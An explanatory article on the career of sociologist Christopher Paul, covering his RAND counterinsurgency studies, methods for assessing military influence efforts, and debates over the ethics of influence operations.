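# Christopher Paul: Career and Work on Information Operations, Strategic Communication and Counterinsurgency

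## Education, posts and sponsors

Christopher Paul is an American sociologist who studies how governments and armed forces use information to influence people, and how governments defeat armed rebellions. He holds the Marine Corps chair in information at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California. Before that he worked for more than twenty years at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization with many US government clients. His best-known works, all from his RAND years, are comparative studies of insurgencies, handbooks on planning and measuring influence, and a short 2016 paper on Russian propaganda.

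Many websites still list Paul's old job. Defense One's *Author Archive* describes him as a senior social scientist at RAND and a professor at its graduate school, which was correct until 2023. Library catalogs have the same problem, because catalogers seldom update a biography after copying it. The University of Tübingen's criminology catalog last revised its record, KrimDok's *Paul, Christopher 1971-*, in December 2024, but took the job title from RAND's staff page as of March 2021. The record still helps distinguish Paul from other authors of the same name, as it identifies him as Christopher Edward Paul, a sociologist with a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

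### Terms of art

The titles of Paul's reports use many overlapping military terms. *Information operations* is the US military's older umbrella term for coordinated efforts to affect what adversaries and other audiences know, think and decide. A staff planning them might treat leaflets, radio broadcasts, deception and the jamming of enemy radios as parts of one effort. The newer term, *operations in the information environment*, means actions that use or affect information to change behavior. Paul's speaker biographies show this change in terms. When the research firm NSI hosted a talk by Paul in July 2016, its *Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda* (2016) listed "information operations" among his research interests. Two years later, CYBERSEC Forum's *Christopher Paul*, a biography for a European cybersecurity conference, listed "operations in the information environment" instead,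 and the rest of the list was nearly the same.

*Strategic communication* means coordinating words and actions across a whole government so that together they support policy goals. A government that promises villagers protection and then shells their village has failed at it, even if its leaflets were good. *Inform, influence and persuade* is the phrase in Paul's RAND reports for Defense Department efforts to change what audiences know, believe or do. *Counterinsurgency* is a government's military, political and economic effort to defeat an armed rebellion, and persuasion is at most one part of it.

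Even specialists do not clearly distinguish the information terms from one another. *Information fires* (2026), a report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists information warfare among the concepts that "remain poorly defined and debated". Two of Paul's reports may well deal with the same activity even if their titles use different terms, and a new term in a title is weak evidence that anyone in the field had started doing something new.

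### From UCLA to RAND

Paul earned his BA, MA and PhD in sociology at UCLA, finishing the doctorate in 2001. He had worked at RAND as adjunct staff since 1996. He spent the 2001–02 academic year on UCLA's statistics faculty and joined RAND full-time in July 2002. Accounts of his time at RAND differ because some count from the full-time appointment, which gives about 21 years, and others from his first adjunct work, which gives about 27.

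Paul carried the mix of sociology and statistics into his research. CYBERSEC Forum lists his methods as comparative historical and case study approaches, quantitative analysis, and evaluation research. Comparative historical research compares whole cases, such as wars, to find which features go with which outcomes. Evaluation research examines whether a program achieved its goals. The insurgency studies rely on comparative methods, and the handbooks on measuring influence rely on evaluation.

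Paul (2004) wrote as an academic sociologist in an early journal article, *The U.S. Military Intervention Decision-Making Process*, where he asked who takes part in American decisions to intervene abroad, and how. He concluded that participation depends heavily on the type of intervention and on how the US bureaucracy organizes itself. These influences operate within what he called "structured contingency", which also affects who takes part and helps make the process look capricious from outside. The article explains the government's behavior without offering it advice, unlike much of the later RAND work, which is written for the government and offers advice throughout.

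At RAND, Paul worked in the Pittsburgh office and became a senior social scientist. In 2016 he was also a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School and an adjunct faculty member at the Center for Economic Development in Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College, according to his byline on *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve*, a RAND commentary written with the former ambassador William Courtney for U.S. News & World Report. The Pardee school, which is RAND's own, opened in 1970. It had the Pardee name from 2004 until 2025, when it became the RAND School of Public Policy, according to the encyclopedia entry *RAND School of Public Policy*. Older biographies of Paul use the earlier name.

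Outside the classroom, Paul spoke mostly to the military and people who work closely with it. By 2016, according to NSI, he had appeared before the House Armed Services Committee, NATO audiences and defense audiences in four other countries. He had also spoken at the Army War College, the Naval War College and the Naval Postgraduate School, which hired him in 2023.

### The Naval Postgraduate School chair

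Major Gregory Carroll reported for the Marine Corps in *Remembering a Hero Through Outcomes* (2023) that the school and the Deputy Commandant for Information, the general who oversees information matters at Marine Corps headquarters, established the chair by formal agreement on April 20, 2023. It honors Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Shea, a Marine communications officer with a master's degree from the school, who was killed by rocket fire near Fallujah, Iraq, in September 2004. Applications closed on May 5, and Paul joined the faculty later that year as the chair's first holder.

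The post has two names, which can be mistaken for two jobs. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Faculty* page calls it the LtCol Kevin Shea Deputy Commandant for Information Chair, while other biographies call it the "Marine Corps Chair for Information". The second name is as old as the chair, since Carroll was already using "USMC Chair for Information" in May 2023. The author biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks, *Christopher Paul*, uses the Marine Corps name and gives 2023 as the year Paul arrived, as the school does. Both the school's page and the AbeBooks biography are undated.

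That biography lists his duties as teaching, research, mentorship, advocacy and policy advising, all on information as a "joint function" and a "warfighting function". In US doctrine, a function is a basic family of tasks that every commander has to plan for, such as intelligence or logistics. Treating information as a function means a commander should plan for its effects from the start rather than hand it to a specialist cell once the main plan is finished.

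Carroll also describes the agreement as a way to align the research of Marines studying at the school with larger Marine Corps initiatives. About 250 Marines were enrolled at the time in 24 curricula. The holder of the chair also helps the Deputy Commandant connect work at headquarters, in the Navy's schools and laboratories, and in the operating forces. The chair is part of the school's Naval Warfare Studies Institute. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, warfare chairs there advise on the research community's capabilities and consult regularly with the fighting communities.

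### RAND and its defense clients

RAND, short for "research and development", began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research project backed by the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It now has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, puts revenue for fiscal year 2025 at $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. The Office of the Secretary of War (the Department of War is the government's current name for the Department of Defense) and other national security agencies supplied $82.1 million of that, the Air Force $55.7 million and the Army $47.1 million, together about 39 percent. These figures are from after Paul left RAND, so they give only a rough idea of the funding mix during his years there.

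RAND gets most of its defense money through federally funded research and development centers, units that a private organization runs to do studies for a government sponsor over the long term. RAND operates three for defense. The Arroyo Center works for the Army and Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force. The National Defense Research Institute has the widest set of clients: the Secretary of Defense's office, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations), the defense agencies, the Navy and the Marine Corps. A single contract worth $417 million covered that institute's studies up to the end of 2025, according to GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract*. The Defense Department committed no money when it signed. In contracts of this type, the two sides agree on terms and a ceiling,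 and client offices then order studies one at a time.

Paul's RAND work served "a range of" Defense Department and other government offices, organizations and commands, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. The report titles listed by CYBERSEC Forum indicate particular readers. One report is written for the Army and draws lessons from others for its future work in the information environment. *Dominating Duffer's Domain* offers lessons to the Marine Corps information operations practitioner, and *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* addresses the department as a whole. A report's intended reader is often the office that paid for it, but not always, and the sponsor can be confirmed only from the funding statement that RAND prints in the report.

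### From a client's question to a published report

The question for a sponsored study usually comes from the client. RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Gregory Treverton, who managed three RAND business units and later chaired the US National Intelligence Council, calls RAND "a contract research house" in *Trying to Help from Outside* (2019). He writes that its staff have a reputation for telling sponsors they are asking the wrong question, and he recalls sponsors begging for an answer, just once, to the question they had asked. He came to side with the sponsors, partly because a client who gets a useful answer may come back and pay for the question the researchers thought more important.

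Once the two sides have agreed on the question, RAND applies its research standards at the project's kickoff, during an in-progress review, and in a review of the finished product. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Among other things, teams have to document their assumptions, data, methods, limitations and sources of support, and their recommendations have to follow logically from their findings. Experts inside and outside RAND review the research, according to RAND's description of itself on a University of Denver careers page.

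Most of the public reports RAND has issued since 1998 are free to download. RAND also does classified work, which goes only to decision-makers, so the public list of a defense researcher's reports may be incomplete.

According to Treverton, such a project needs a committed lieutenant colonel, or a civilian of similar rank, as well as a general's interest. That person keeps the funding flowing, arranges contacts for the researchers and gets around obstacles. The researchers therefore rely on the client for access as well as money, which matters when judging their studies.

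### Does the client's money shape the work?

A sponsor could influence research by pressing researchers for a convenient answer or by choosing which questions get studied. RAND's safeguards mainly address the first risk. RAND's *Research Integrity* sets out conflict-of-interest screening of projects, mandatory disclosure and staff training. The safeguards also include open publication and disclosure of who paid. Publication is probably the most useful to an outsider, since anyone can check a free report's reasoning against its evidence and see who paid for it. However, the descriptions of these safeguards all come from RAND, and they don't prove that every project met the written standards.

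Sponsors' influence on the choice of question is harder to guard against. RAND treats framing the problem as part of the job. Its earlier standards, *Standards for High-Quality Research*, in a copy posted online by Andy Liao (2006), begin by requiring that the research problem be well formulated, in as full a context as possible. The habit of arguing with sponsors, which Treverton describes, also helps. RAND also uses philanthropic gifts and a modest endowment, which clients do not control, for projects too new or too urgent to find a client. Contributions came to $59.2 million in fiscal 2025, or about 13 percent of revenue, though donors earmark part of that for particular purposes.

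A defense office that runs influence programs has good reason to pay for a study of how to run them better, and much less reason to pay for one on whether to run them at all. Paul's titles fit that pattern, with "lessons" for Army operations and Marine practitioners and ways of "assessing and evaluating" existing efforts. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and a study of how to measure influence can easily embarrass an office whose program has none to show. The list includes no study of whether such programs should be run, but that is little evidence of how Paul would have answered the question.

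The move to Monterey brought Paul closer to the Marine Corps, which was already a sponsor of RAND's National Defense Research Institute, according to RAND's *About NSRD*. The Corps then helped to create the chair that Paul holds, and its priorities are written into the agreement. RAND says it does not advocate for specific policies, but the biography at AbeBooks lists advocacy among the duties of the chair. Paul's arguments after 2023 that the US military should take information more seriously may well be right, but making them is now part of his job.

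## How the counterinsurgency studies compared wars

Before he compared counterinsurgency wars, Paul compared US decisions to intervene militarily. His book *Marines on the beach* (2008) covers four interventions in Latin America: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994. Paul wrote a detailed history of each, worked out who took part in the decision and how, and examined the roles of the national interest, legitimacy and the legacies of earlier policies. He discusses Afghanistan and Iraq only when considering the broader implications.

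A researcher with only four cases can consider nearly every detail of each. But all four decisions ended in an intervention, so comparing them reveals more about why Washington intervenes than about what would have led it not to. The two counterinsurgency studies that Paul led at RAND include both winners and losers, but they cover far too many wars for anyone to keep every detail in mind, so they required a different method.

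### Thirty wars in ones and zeros

In 2010, RAND published *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers: Sources of Success in Counterinsurgency*, by Paul, Colin Clarke and Beth Grill. The sponsor, an office under the Secretary of Defense, wanted to know whether strategic communication had helped governments defeat insurgencies. The team's proposed method could test other approaches with little extra effort, so the study grew to cover 20.

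The team started from a list of 89 insurgencies that their RAND colleague Martin Libicki had compiled. In each, a state fought a nonstate group that wanted to take over a government or region, or to change policy by force. Each killed at least 1,000 people, averaging at least 100 a year, with at least 100 dead on each side. Libicki left out coups and insurrections. Paul, Clarke and Grill chose the 30 finished wars that had begun most recently, all of which started and ended between 1978 and 2008. They stopped at 30 because of the time and money each case study required.

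Some of these wars lasted 20 years and changed character, so an analyst divided each into two to five phases. A new phase began when either side's approach or the outside conditions changed substantially. That produced 86 phases, but the main tests use only the decisive phase of each war, which was usually the last. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the decisive phase was instead the second, when the Armenian insurgents seized most of the territory they wanted. In the third, the government was pushing them back when Russia forced a settlement that left them holding much of that territory.

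For every phase, the analyst marked 76 factors as present (1) or absent (0), such as whether the government side used collective punishment or delivered on its promises. The evidence came from English-language histories, which were plentiful for Central America and sparse for much of Africa. The team met regularly to discuss borderline scores and reworded or dropped factors that were too hard to judge.

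The analysts counted a war as a government win if the government stayed in power, kept control of the disputed region and made no major concessions, such as sharing power. If it kept power and control but made major concessions, the outcome was mixed, and the analyst decided which side it favored. By these rules, governments won eight of the 30 wars and lost 22. Nine of the losses were mixed outcomes that favored the insurgents, and one of the wins, El Salvador, was a mixed outcome that favored the government.

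### Which approaches went with winning

Paul, Clarke and Grill took their 20 approaches from the existing literature and represented most of them by a group of factors. They counted a government as having used an approach if it had enough of those factors, and they chose whichever threshold best separated winners from losers. Strategic communication had seven factors, and the best threshold was two, which all eight winners but only two losers reached.

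These are some of the results from RAND:

| Approach | Present in government losses (of 22) | Present in government wins (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing insurgents' tangible support | 0 | 8 |
| Border control | 1 | 8 |
| Pacification | 1 | 8 |
| Strategic communication | 2 | 8 |
| Development | 0 | 4 |
| Flexibility and adaptability | 6 | 8 |
| Democracy | 7 | 8 |
| Resettling civilians | 8 | 1 |
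| "Crush them" (escalating repression and collective punishment) | 18 | 2 |

Thirteen approaches received strong support, although one of them is really advice for insurgents, who tended to win if they could keep their forces supplied and avoid critical mistakes. Democracy and the legitimate use of force received some support. (The results add up to 21 because the team had split legitimacy in two.) Three approaches could not be tested. The team reported strong evidence against resettlement, "crush them" and a set of strategies that insurgents use to win support. I would not read much into the last finding.

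Insurgents used such strategies in all 22 government losses and in seven of the eight wins, so their use hardly distinguishes wins from losses.

The study's clearest result concerns tangible support, meaning the fighters, materiel, money, intelligence and safe havens that keep an insurgency going. Every winning government disrupted at least three of the ten factors that the team used to measure this support, and no losing government disrupted more than two. In *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008*, Paul, Clarke and Grill call the ability to cut tangible support the single best predictor of success.

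In 25 of the wars, tangible support followed popular support, as the usual advice about winning over the population would suggest. In the other five, it did not. The governments of Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan had majority support in the area of conflict but failed to cut the insurgents' supplies, which came mainly from abroad, and all three lost. Turkey and Croatia lacked majority support but cut the supplies and won. Paul and his coauthors conclude that the population is the key to a war only if it is the insurgents' main source of supply. That conclusion rests on only five wars, though all five are consistent with it.

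Repression in the decisive phase of a war was associated with defeat. Governments that used both escalating repression and collective punishment won two wars out of 20, while the others won six out of ten. Earlier in a war, repression often seemed to work. In 14 of the 22 losses, the government used it to gain the upper hand for a phase and then lost the war. Tajikistan's government and its Russian allies beat back the insurgents this way in the mid-1990s, but alienated the population further. Some of the correlation may exist because governments that are already losing have more reason to turn to repression.

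Early setbacks mattered less than one might expect. Counterinsurgents had the advantage in every phase only in Senegal and Croatia, and in Peru, Sierra Leone and Uganda they had it only in the final phase.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

Testing approaches one at a time can miss combinations that work only together. To find them, the team used qualitative comparative analysis, a method from the sociologist Charles Ragin. It treats each case as a row of ones and zeros, and uses Boolean algebra (the algebra of true and false) to find the shortest combinations of factors that account for the outcomes. The five wars in this table are invented:

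| Invented war | Supplies cut | Police trusted | Radio campaign | Government won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wars A and B differ only in the radio campaign, and the government won both, so the radio campaign isn't needed to explain the victories. Cutting supplies is not enough alone, because the government in war C did that and lost. Trusted police are not enough either, because the government in war D had them and lost. The shortest explanation of victory is therefore the combination of cut supplies and trusted police. Ragin calls such a minimal combination a prime implicant.

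Now suppose that wars C and D had never happened. Cutting supplies and having trusted police would each perfectly separate the wins from the loss. The algebra would give both answers, with no way to choose between them, because no government had one without the other.

The real wars produced a similar result. The team entered the 12 strongly supported government approaches, which allow 4,096 combinations, but the 30 wars covered only 18. Peru, Senegal and Sierra Leone had all 12 approaches, every winner had at least eight, and ten losers had none. The analysis produced 16 solutions, each of which separated wins from losses perfectly. One used only the reduction of tangible support. Others combined strategic communication with reduced cross-border support, or pacification with adaptability.

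A reviewer suggested that the low thresholds were to blame because they made it easy for a government to get credit for an approach. Stricter thresholds reduced the 16 solutions to four. In one, reducing tangible support still worked alone, and the other three all included good intelligence. The authors warn against giving this result much weight because it depended on two wars, in Algeria and Burundi.

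Paul and his coauthors conclude that good practices "run in packs" and that nobody can rank them using these data. That is a fair reading, but it leaves a government with a limited budget in a difficult position. They recommend doing many things at once partly because the study couldn't show which of them matter.

### Turkey on the scorecard

The team also combined factors in a much simpler way. They listed 15 good practices or conditions and 12 bad ones, counted one point for each that was present in a war, and subtracted the bad total from the good. Every winning counterinsurgent force scored between +5 and +13, and every losing one between −10 and 0.

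Turkey's war against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), from 1984 to 1999, shows how the scoring works. In the decisive phase, Turkey earned good points for reducing tangible support, for having adequate intelligence, and for strategic communication, which required two of the seven factors. It did not earn the point for majority popular support in the area of conflict. It received a bad point for combining collective punishment with escalating repression, but none for failing to adapt. In total, it had 11 good points and five bad ones, for a balance of +6. Among the winners, only Croatia scored lower.

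Historians might instead explain Turkey's war with the PKK by the capture of the group's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, who had made sure that it had no successor ready. Paul, Clarke and Grill reply that Turkey had a clearly positive balance by then, so the case needs no special explanation. I think this answers less than it appears to.

A score of +6 does not show whether Turkey would have won anyway or whether the war would have continued for years if Öcalan had escaped.

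The authors recommend that commanders keep such a scorecard during a war and change course if the balance is poor. Several of the good points depend on the local government, so an outside ally can't supply them. In RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), Paul advised Washington to be wary of backing governments that make little effort of their own.

### From 30 wars to 71

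Molly Dunigan joined the three authors for *Paths to Victory: Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (2013), which added 41 wars, including those in Malaya, South Vietnam, Northern Ireland and Sri Lanka, for a total of 71. By the team's count, these are all the insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. RAND says the new study supersedes the old one in most respects.

The quantitative comparison uses only 59 of the 71 wars. In *Paths to victory*, a short article about the study, Paul explains that the team removed wars fought "against the tide of history", whose outcomes depended on the end of colonialism or apartheid rather than on how well the government fought. This makes sense for a reader who wants lessons for present-day wars, but it also means the team judged what caused some outcomes before testing for causes. Removing wars that good practice could not have won will tend to make good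 practice look more decisive in those that remain.

The team collected nearly 300 factors for each war and tested 24 concepts, of which 17 received strong support and one had strong evidence against it. Paul summarized the main findings for Australian readers in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013). Three things were present in every government win and never all present in a loss:

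- a flexible and adaptable counterinsurgent force
- commitment and motivation on the part of the local government and its forces
- a successful reduction of the insurgents' tangible support

Every government that won became strong enough to force the insurgents to fight as guerrillas, though some managed this only later in the war. The quality of the government's forces mattered more than their size.

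The larger set also helped with a problem the authors had acknowledged in 2010. Outsiders had led the government side in only three of the first 30 wars and had lost all three, which was too little evidence for American readers, whose forces would always be outsiders. In the new set, external forces fought for the government in 28 wars, and the government won 14 of them. Governments without such help won at about the same rate. Large ground deployments did about as well as advisers, special forces and air power, except in wars where foreign professional ground troops fought for the insurgents. No government won a war of that kind without foreign ground troops of its own.

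### How much the comparison can prove

An appendix to the 2010 report lists criticisms from reviewers and early audiences and responds to them. One criticism is the small number of cases. Paul and his coauthors reply that they needed no significance tests because they studied every insurgency in the period that met their criteria, not a sample. That reasoning works for describing 1978 to 2008, but anyone who uses the results to plan for a future war is treating the 30 cases as a sample. The wars are also not fully independent, since three of them are successive wars in Afghanistan.

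The claim that the scorecard "perfectly predicts" outcomes is also too strong. The team chose some of the 27 items because they correlated with winning or losing in these same wars, so a good fit was likely. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) more accurately write in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* that the balance of practices "discriminates" wins from losses. With 41 more wars added, the scorecard again separated the winners from the losers in 2013. But the team had by then revised it to 15 good items and 11 bad ones, so this was not a clean test of the original.

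Hindsight is probably a bigger problem. The analyst who scored a war had read its whole history and knew who won. Many of the factors require judgment, such as whether a government was competent or its forces adapted, and it is easy to see competence in a winner. The authors say that having a second analyst score each war would have cost too much. They accept that some scores are probably wrong, but argue that small errors would not change the findings. The five-point gap between the best loser and the worst winner protects against random mistakes but not against hindsight, which would push winners' scores up and losers' scores down and so help to create the gap.

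Some factors may also be results of winning. One measure of tangible support is whether the insurgents were unable to maintain or grow their force, and an insurgency in that position is already losing. Paul and his coauthors declined to test amnesties, which appeared in five wins and no losses, because an amnesty may result from the end of a war rather than cause it. They were less strict with the other factors. One reviewer compared the reasoning to saying that driving a Mercedes makes people successful because successful people drive them. Paul and his coauthors reply that nearly all of the approaches, unlike the car, could plausibly affect the outcome, and that they make no strong causal claims, but their recommendations still assume that adopting the practices will help.

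Deciding when a war has ended is another problem. Libicki's list used a minimum number of deaths to decide this, so Turkey counts as a win in 1999 even though fighting with the PKK had resumed by the time the report came out. Leaving out unfinished wars also removes some of the longest. The 30 wars lasted 8.2 years on average, compared with 12.3 for all the finished wars on the list.

In *Counterinsurgency Scorecard*, Paul, Clarke and colleagues (2013) applied the method to a war still in progress by having experts score Afghanistan as of early 2013. Its score matched those of the lowest-scoring historical winners. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, but this doesn't refute the scorecard, because foreign forces had largely withdrawn by then and the score would presumably have been lower. However, the historical scores come from each war's decisive phase, and the 2010 report leaves open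 how to recognize that phase while the war is still going on.

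## Planning and measuring military influence

All eight winning governments in the 2010 counterinsurgency study had practiced strategic communication to some degree, but commanders can't learn how to do it from the study's binary scores. Paul wrote two reference books that deal with the subject more directly, *Information Operations—Doctrine and Practice* (2008) and *Strategic Communication: Origins, Concepts, and Current Debates* (2011), which CYBERSEC Forum lists as commercial titles rather than RAND reports. He also presented his views to a House Armed Services subcommittee in July 2011. His later RAND work covers how to tell whether an attempt at influence has worked and when it is right to make one.

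### Actions communicate

Paul told the subcommittee that the government had been using the phrase "strategic communication" for ten years without agreeing on a definition. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Ten Years On* (2011), he would accept almost any definition that kept four points: informing, influencing and persuading people is important; doing it well takes clear objectives; different parts of the government have to coordinate to avoid what he called "information fratricide", in which their messages damage one another; and actions also communicate.

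He thought the last point particularly important because officials often forgot it. They planned press releases and broadcasts but left out everything else the government was doing.

Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who had left the Defense Department a few weeks earlier, described a case from Afghanistan at the hearing. Coalition spokesmen used to deny reports of civilian deaths or claim that the dead were all "bad guys". Later they started their responses by expressing regret for any loss of innocent life. Brooks thought this was a significant improvement, and it probably was, but she offered no evidence of how Afghans received it. The improvement was also in what spokesmen said, and on Paul's account, what the coalition did to avoid killing civilians would have mattered at least as much.

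Paul's most practical proposal was the "information end state", which he credited to Dennis Murphy of the Army War College. Suppose a commander orders subordinates to remove the insurgents from a village. They could carry out the order in a way that turns every resident against them. If the order adds that noncombatants must remain neutral or better toward the friendly force, this rules out some methods, and subordinates who don't know any others have a reason to find someone who does. The addition takes only one more line in an order, but someone then has to find out what the villagers think. Paul repeated the recommendation in a 2012 journal article, *Challenges Facing U.S. Government and Department of Defense Efforts in Strategic Communication*.

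Coordination between departments is harder. Paul's example of success was Australia's mission to the Solomon Islands, where the heads of the diplomatic, police and military contingents appeared in public together. If asked a question they had not settled, they conferred on the spot before answering. He conceded that this would not always be practical, and that in Washington no executive department has real authority over another. He therefore put much of his hope in "communication mindedness", the habit of asking what a planned action will communicate before taking it. He still recommended it five years later in *On Strategic Communications Today* (2016), along with more staff and better tools.

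### Persuasion and falsehood

Paul told Congress that strategic communication could not inform people without influencing them, because a speaker always chooses facts for some purpose. Some officials wanted to limit it to informing. Paul thought the government should instead be "unashamedly" in the business of persuasion, without any falsehood, partial truths or spin.

The Modern War Institute's *US Military Doctrine Treats Information and Influence as the Same Thing* argues that the military has gone too far in merging the two. It notes that in 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a new name for psychological operations because the old one suggested brainwashing and deceit, even though the work relied on truthful information. Paul may be right that all information influences someone, but that doesn't mean a press office and a unit trained to change foreign behavior do the same job.

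If every speaker selects facts for a purpose, as Paul argues, then every statement is in some sense a partial truth, and the second half's ban on partial truths would forbid all statements. The rule makes sense only as a ban on selections that mislead.

Paul recommended that the military separate "virtuous persuasion" from deception and manipulation, but he did not ask it to give up deception. Information operations include both deception and leaflets, and an audience that knows this has some reason to doubt the leaflets.

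### From an objective to a measurement

By 2015 the Defense Department was spending more than $250 million a year on influence efforts at the strategic and operational levels, but had trouble showing what the spending achieved. Two Pentagon offices, one of them the policy directorate for information operations, sponsored a RAND project on how to do better. *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* (Paul, Yeats and colleagues, 2015) drew on a wide literature review and more than 100 interviews. The interviewees included 33 people who had conducted or assessed defense influence efforts and 44 who worked in marketing, public relations or public communication. The team found the most useful lessons where academic evaluation research overlaps with public communication, a field that includes health campaigns.

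Their method starts with a clear, realistic and measurable objective. "Improve relations with the population" does not qualify, because nobody could tell when the effort had achieved it. Planners also have to decide how much change would be enough.

The next step is a theory of change, a statement of how the planned activities will lead to the objective. In a short worked example, Paul (2017) advises planners to build it backward from the objective to the activities and resources needed. Working backward makes it easier to spot a bad assumption or an obstacle that would block progress partway to the objective.

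Planners then need a baseline, measured before the activity begins, and measures for the links in the chain as well as for the final result. Paul recommends picking several measures that can detect failure as well as success. Staff should collect the data the same way throughout, because otherwise a change in the numbers may only reflect a change in the survey. Military units find this difficult because attitudes can take years to shift, and people rotate out long before that.

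### A failed program and a failed theory

Paul and colleagues distinguish two reasons an effort may not produce its intended result. In a program failure, the staff did not carry out the plan properly. In a theory failure, they did, but the plan was based on a wrong idea of how people would respond.

The following example uses invented numbers. A force wants residents of a district to report roadside bombs to a phone line. Its objective is to raise tips from 40 to 80 a month within six months. It plans radio spots that give the number and explain that callers stay anonymous. The theory of change is that residents will hear the spots, come to know and trust the line, and call. The table shows two ways the campaign could turn out.

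| Link in the chain (illustrative numbers) | Baseline | Target | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spots aired per week | 0 | 70 | 14 | 70 |
| Residents who heard a spot | 0% | 50% | 6% | 55% |
| Residents who know the line and trust it | 10% | 40% | 12% | 45% |
| Tips per month | 40 | 80 | 42 | 41 |

A commander who counted only the tips would see almost the same disappointing figure in both cases. Outcome A is a program failure. The station aired a fifth of the spots and hardly anyone heard them, so the theory remains untested. The sensible response is to get the spots on the air.

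In outcome B, residents heard the message and believed it but did not call, so the staff met every target except the last. Perhaps residents expect the insurgents to punish the whole village after a bomb is found, in which case anonymity would protect nobody. The theory failed at its last step, the assumption that residents who believed the message would call, so buying more airtime would waste money.

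Even if tips rose from 40 to 80, the broadcasts might not be the main cause. If tips also rose from 40 to 75 in a similar district nearby that never received the broadcasts, the campaign would account for only about five of the 40 extra tips. The desk reference therefore goes beyond baselines to cover experiments and other comparisons, including a trial of radio messages meant to reduce child mortality in Burkina Faso. Such comparisons are easier to arrange for a peacetime health campaign than for a military operation, because commanders will rarely leave a district alone to provide a comparison.

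Brooks had told Congress in 2011 that the government needed "a little bit less of an obsession with metrics", arguing that influence works slowly and is more art than science. *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments*, written by a military assessor for the Information Professionals Association, a nonprofit for people in this field, concedes much of this. It says that complete attribution of effects to most information activities "will never occur", but that assessors can still reduce a commander's uncertainty. Paul and colleagues similarly argue that a narrow, underfunded assessment is better than none if the staff does it well. Brooks's objection is strongest against demands for quick proof of a final result. Measuring each link partly answers it, because staff can learn within weeks that nobody heard the broadcast, even if the effect on behavior takes years.

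The desk reference opens with the question of how effective the department's influence efforts are. It offers advice on how to find out, but does not include a judgment on whether the $250 million spent on them has worked.

### When influence is ethical

An influence effort can pass all of those measurements and still be unethical, a problem RAND addressed in *Planning Ethical Influence Operations* (August 2023). According to RAND's abstract, reposted on a blog in 2024, the Defense Department had no framework for considering the ethics of an influence activity apart from legal review. The main ethical objection to influence is that it threatens autonomy, a person's ability to make up their own mind. The report accepts that this makes influence morally fraught, but holds that some situations can justify it.

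Their framework applies the principles of necessity, effectiveness and proportionality in three phases, as RAND summarizes it: an initial screening, a full assessment of the ethical risks, and a written justification. The dictionary site Multitran quotes five tests from RAND's website:

1. The effort seeks a legitimate outcome.
2. The effort is necessary to reach that outcome.
3. The means harm nobody, or only people who are liable to harm.
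4. The effort is very likely to succeed.
5. It has no second-order effects beyond those intended.

In the ethics of war, people are "liable to harm" if they have lost the usual protection against attack, as enemy fighters have. An effort that fails some of the tests may go ahead only if its expected benefit substantially outweighs the likely harm.

In September 2022, the Pentagon began a sweeping review of its clandestine psychological operations after Twitter and Facebook removed two sets of fake accounts that they suspected the US military of running. In *Pentagon PSYOP Scandal Demands an Urgent Debate on Propaganda Ethics*, Briant (2022) called for a public debate about such operations.

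If the accounts had a legitimate aim, such as answering hostile propaganda, they would pass the first test. The second test is whether messages under the government's own name could have achieved that aim. A planner might reply that the audience distrusts the US government and would ignore them. But using the accounts for that reason hides from people a fact they would want to take into account, which is a clear case of the threat to autonomy. It is therefore doubtful that the accounts pass the third test, even if every post was true, since ordinary social media users are not liable to harm.

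On the fourth test, the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the accounts, concluded that the data showed the limits of inauthentic tactics for building influence online. The assessor quoted earlier gave this conclusion little weight because engagement figures measure an operation's output, not its effects. The objection is fair, but it leaves no evidence that the operation succeeded either. The accounts clearly did badly on the fifth test, because their exposure embarrassed the Pentagon and gave audiences a reason to suspect genuine local voices that agree with the United States. Only a large and well-supported benefit could have justified the accounts, and there is no public evidence of one.

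### What critics say

The framework requires planners to write down their reasoning, so the people who approve an operation can dispute a particular step. However, the people estimating the operation's benefits and harms will usually be planners who want it to go ahead, and the exception for large benefits gives them considerable discretion. The framework also doesn't meet Briant's demand for public debate, because the justification is shared only within the Defense Department.

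*What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper published four days before RAND's framework, proposes different criteria: whether the operation is open about its origins, the quality of its content, and what it calls on people to do. It applies them to the US government's campaign to sell the Iraq war, climate change denial, and an Indian party's use of WhatsApp. The fake accounts of 2022 would fail the criterion on origins. Outsiders can apply much of this approach to what they see, whereas RAND's tests depend on intentions and forecasts that only the planners know. The two approaches differ most on concealment by governments, which Carnegie's criteria count against an operation from the start but RAND's could excuse for a good enough reason.

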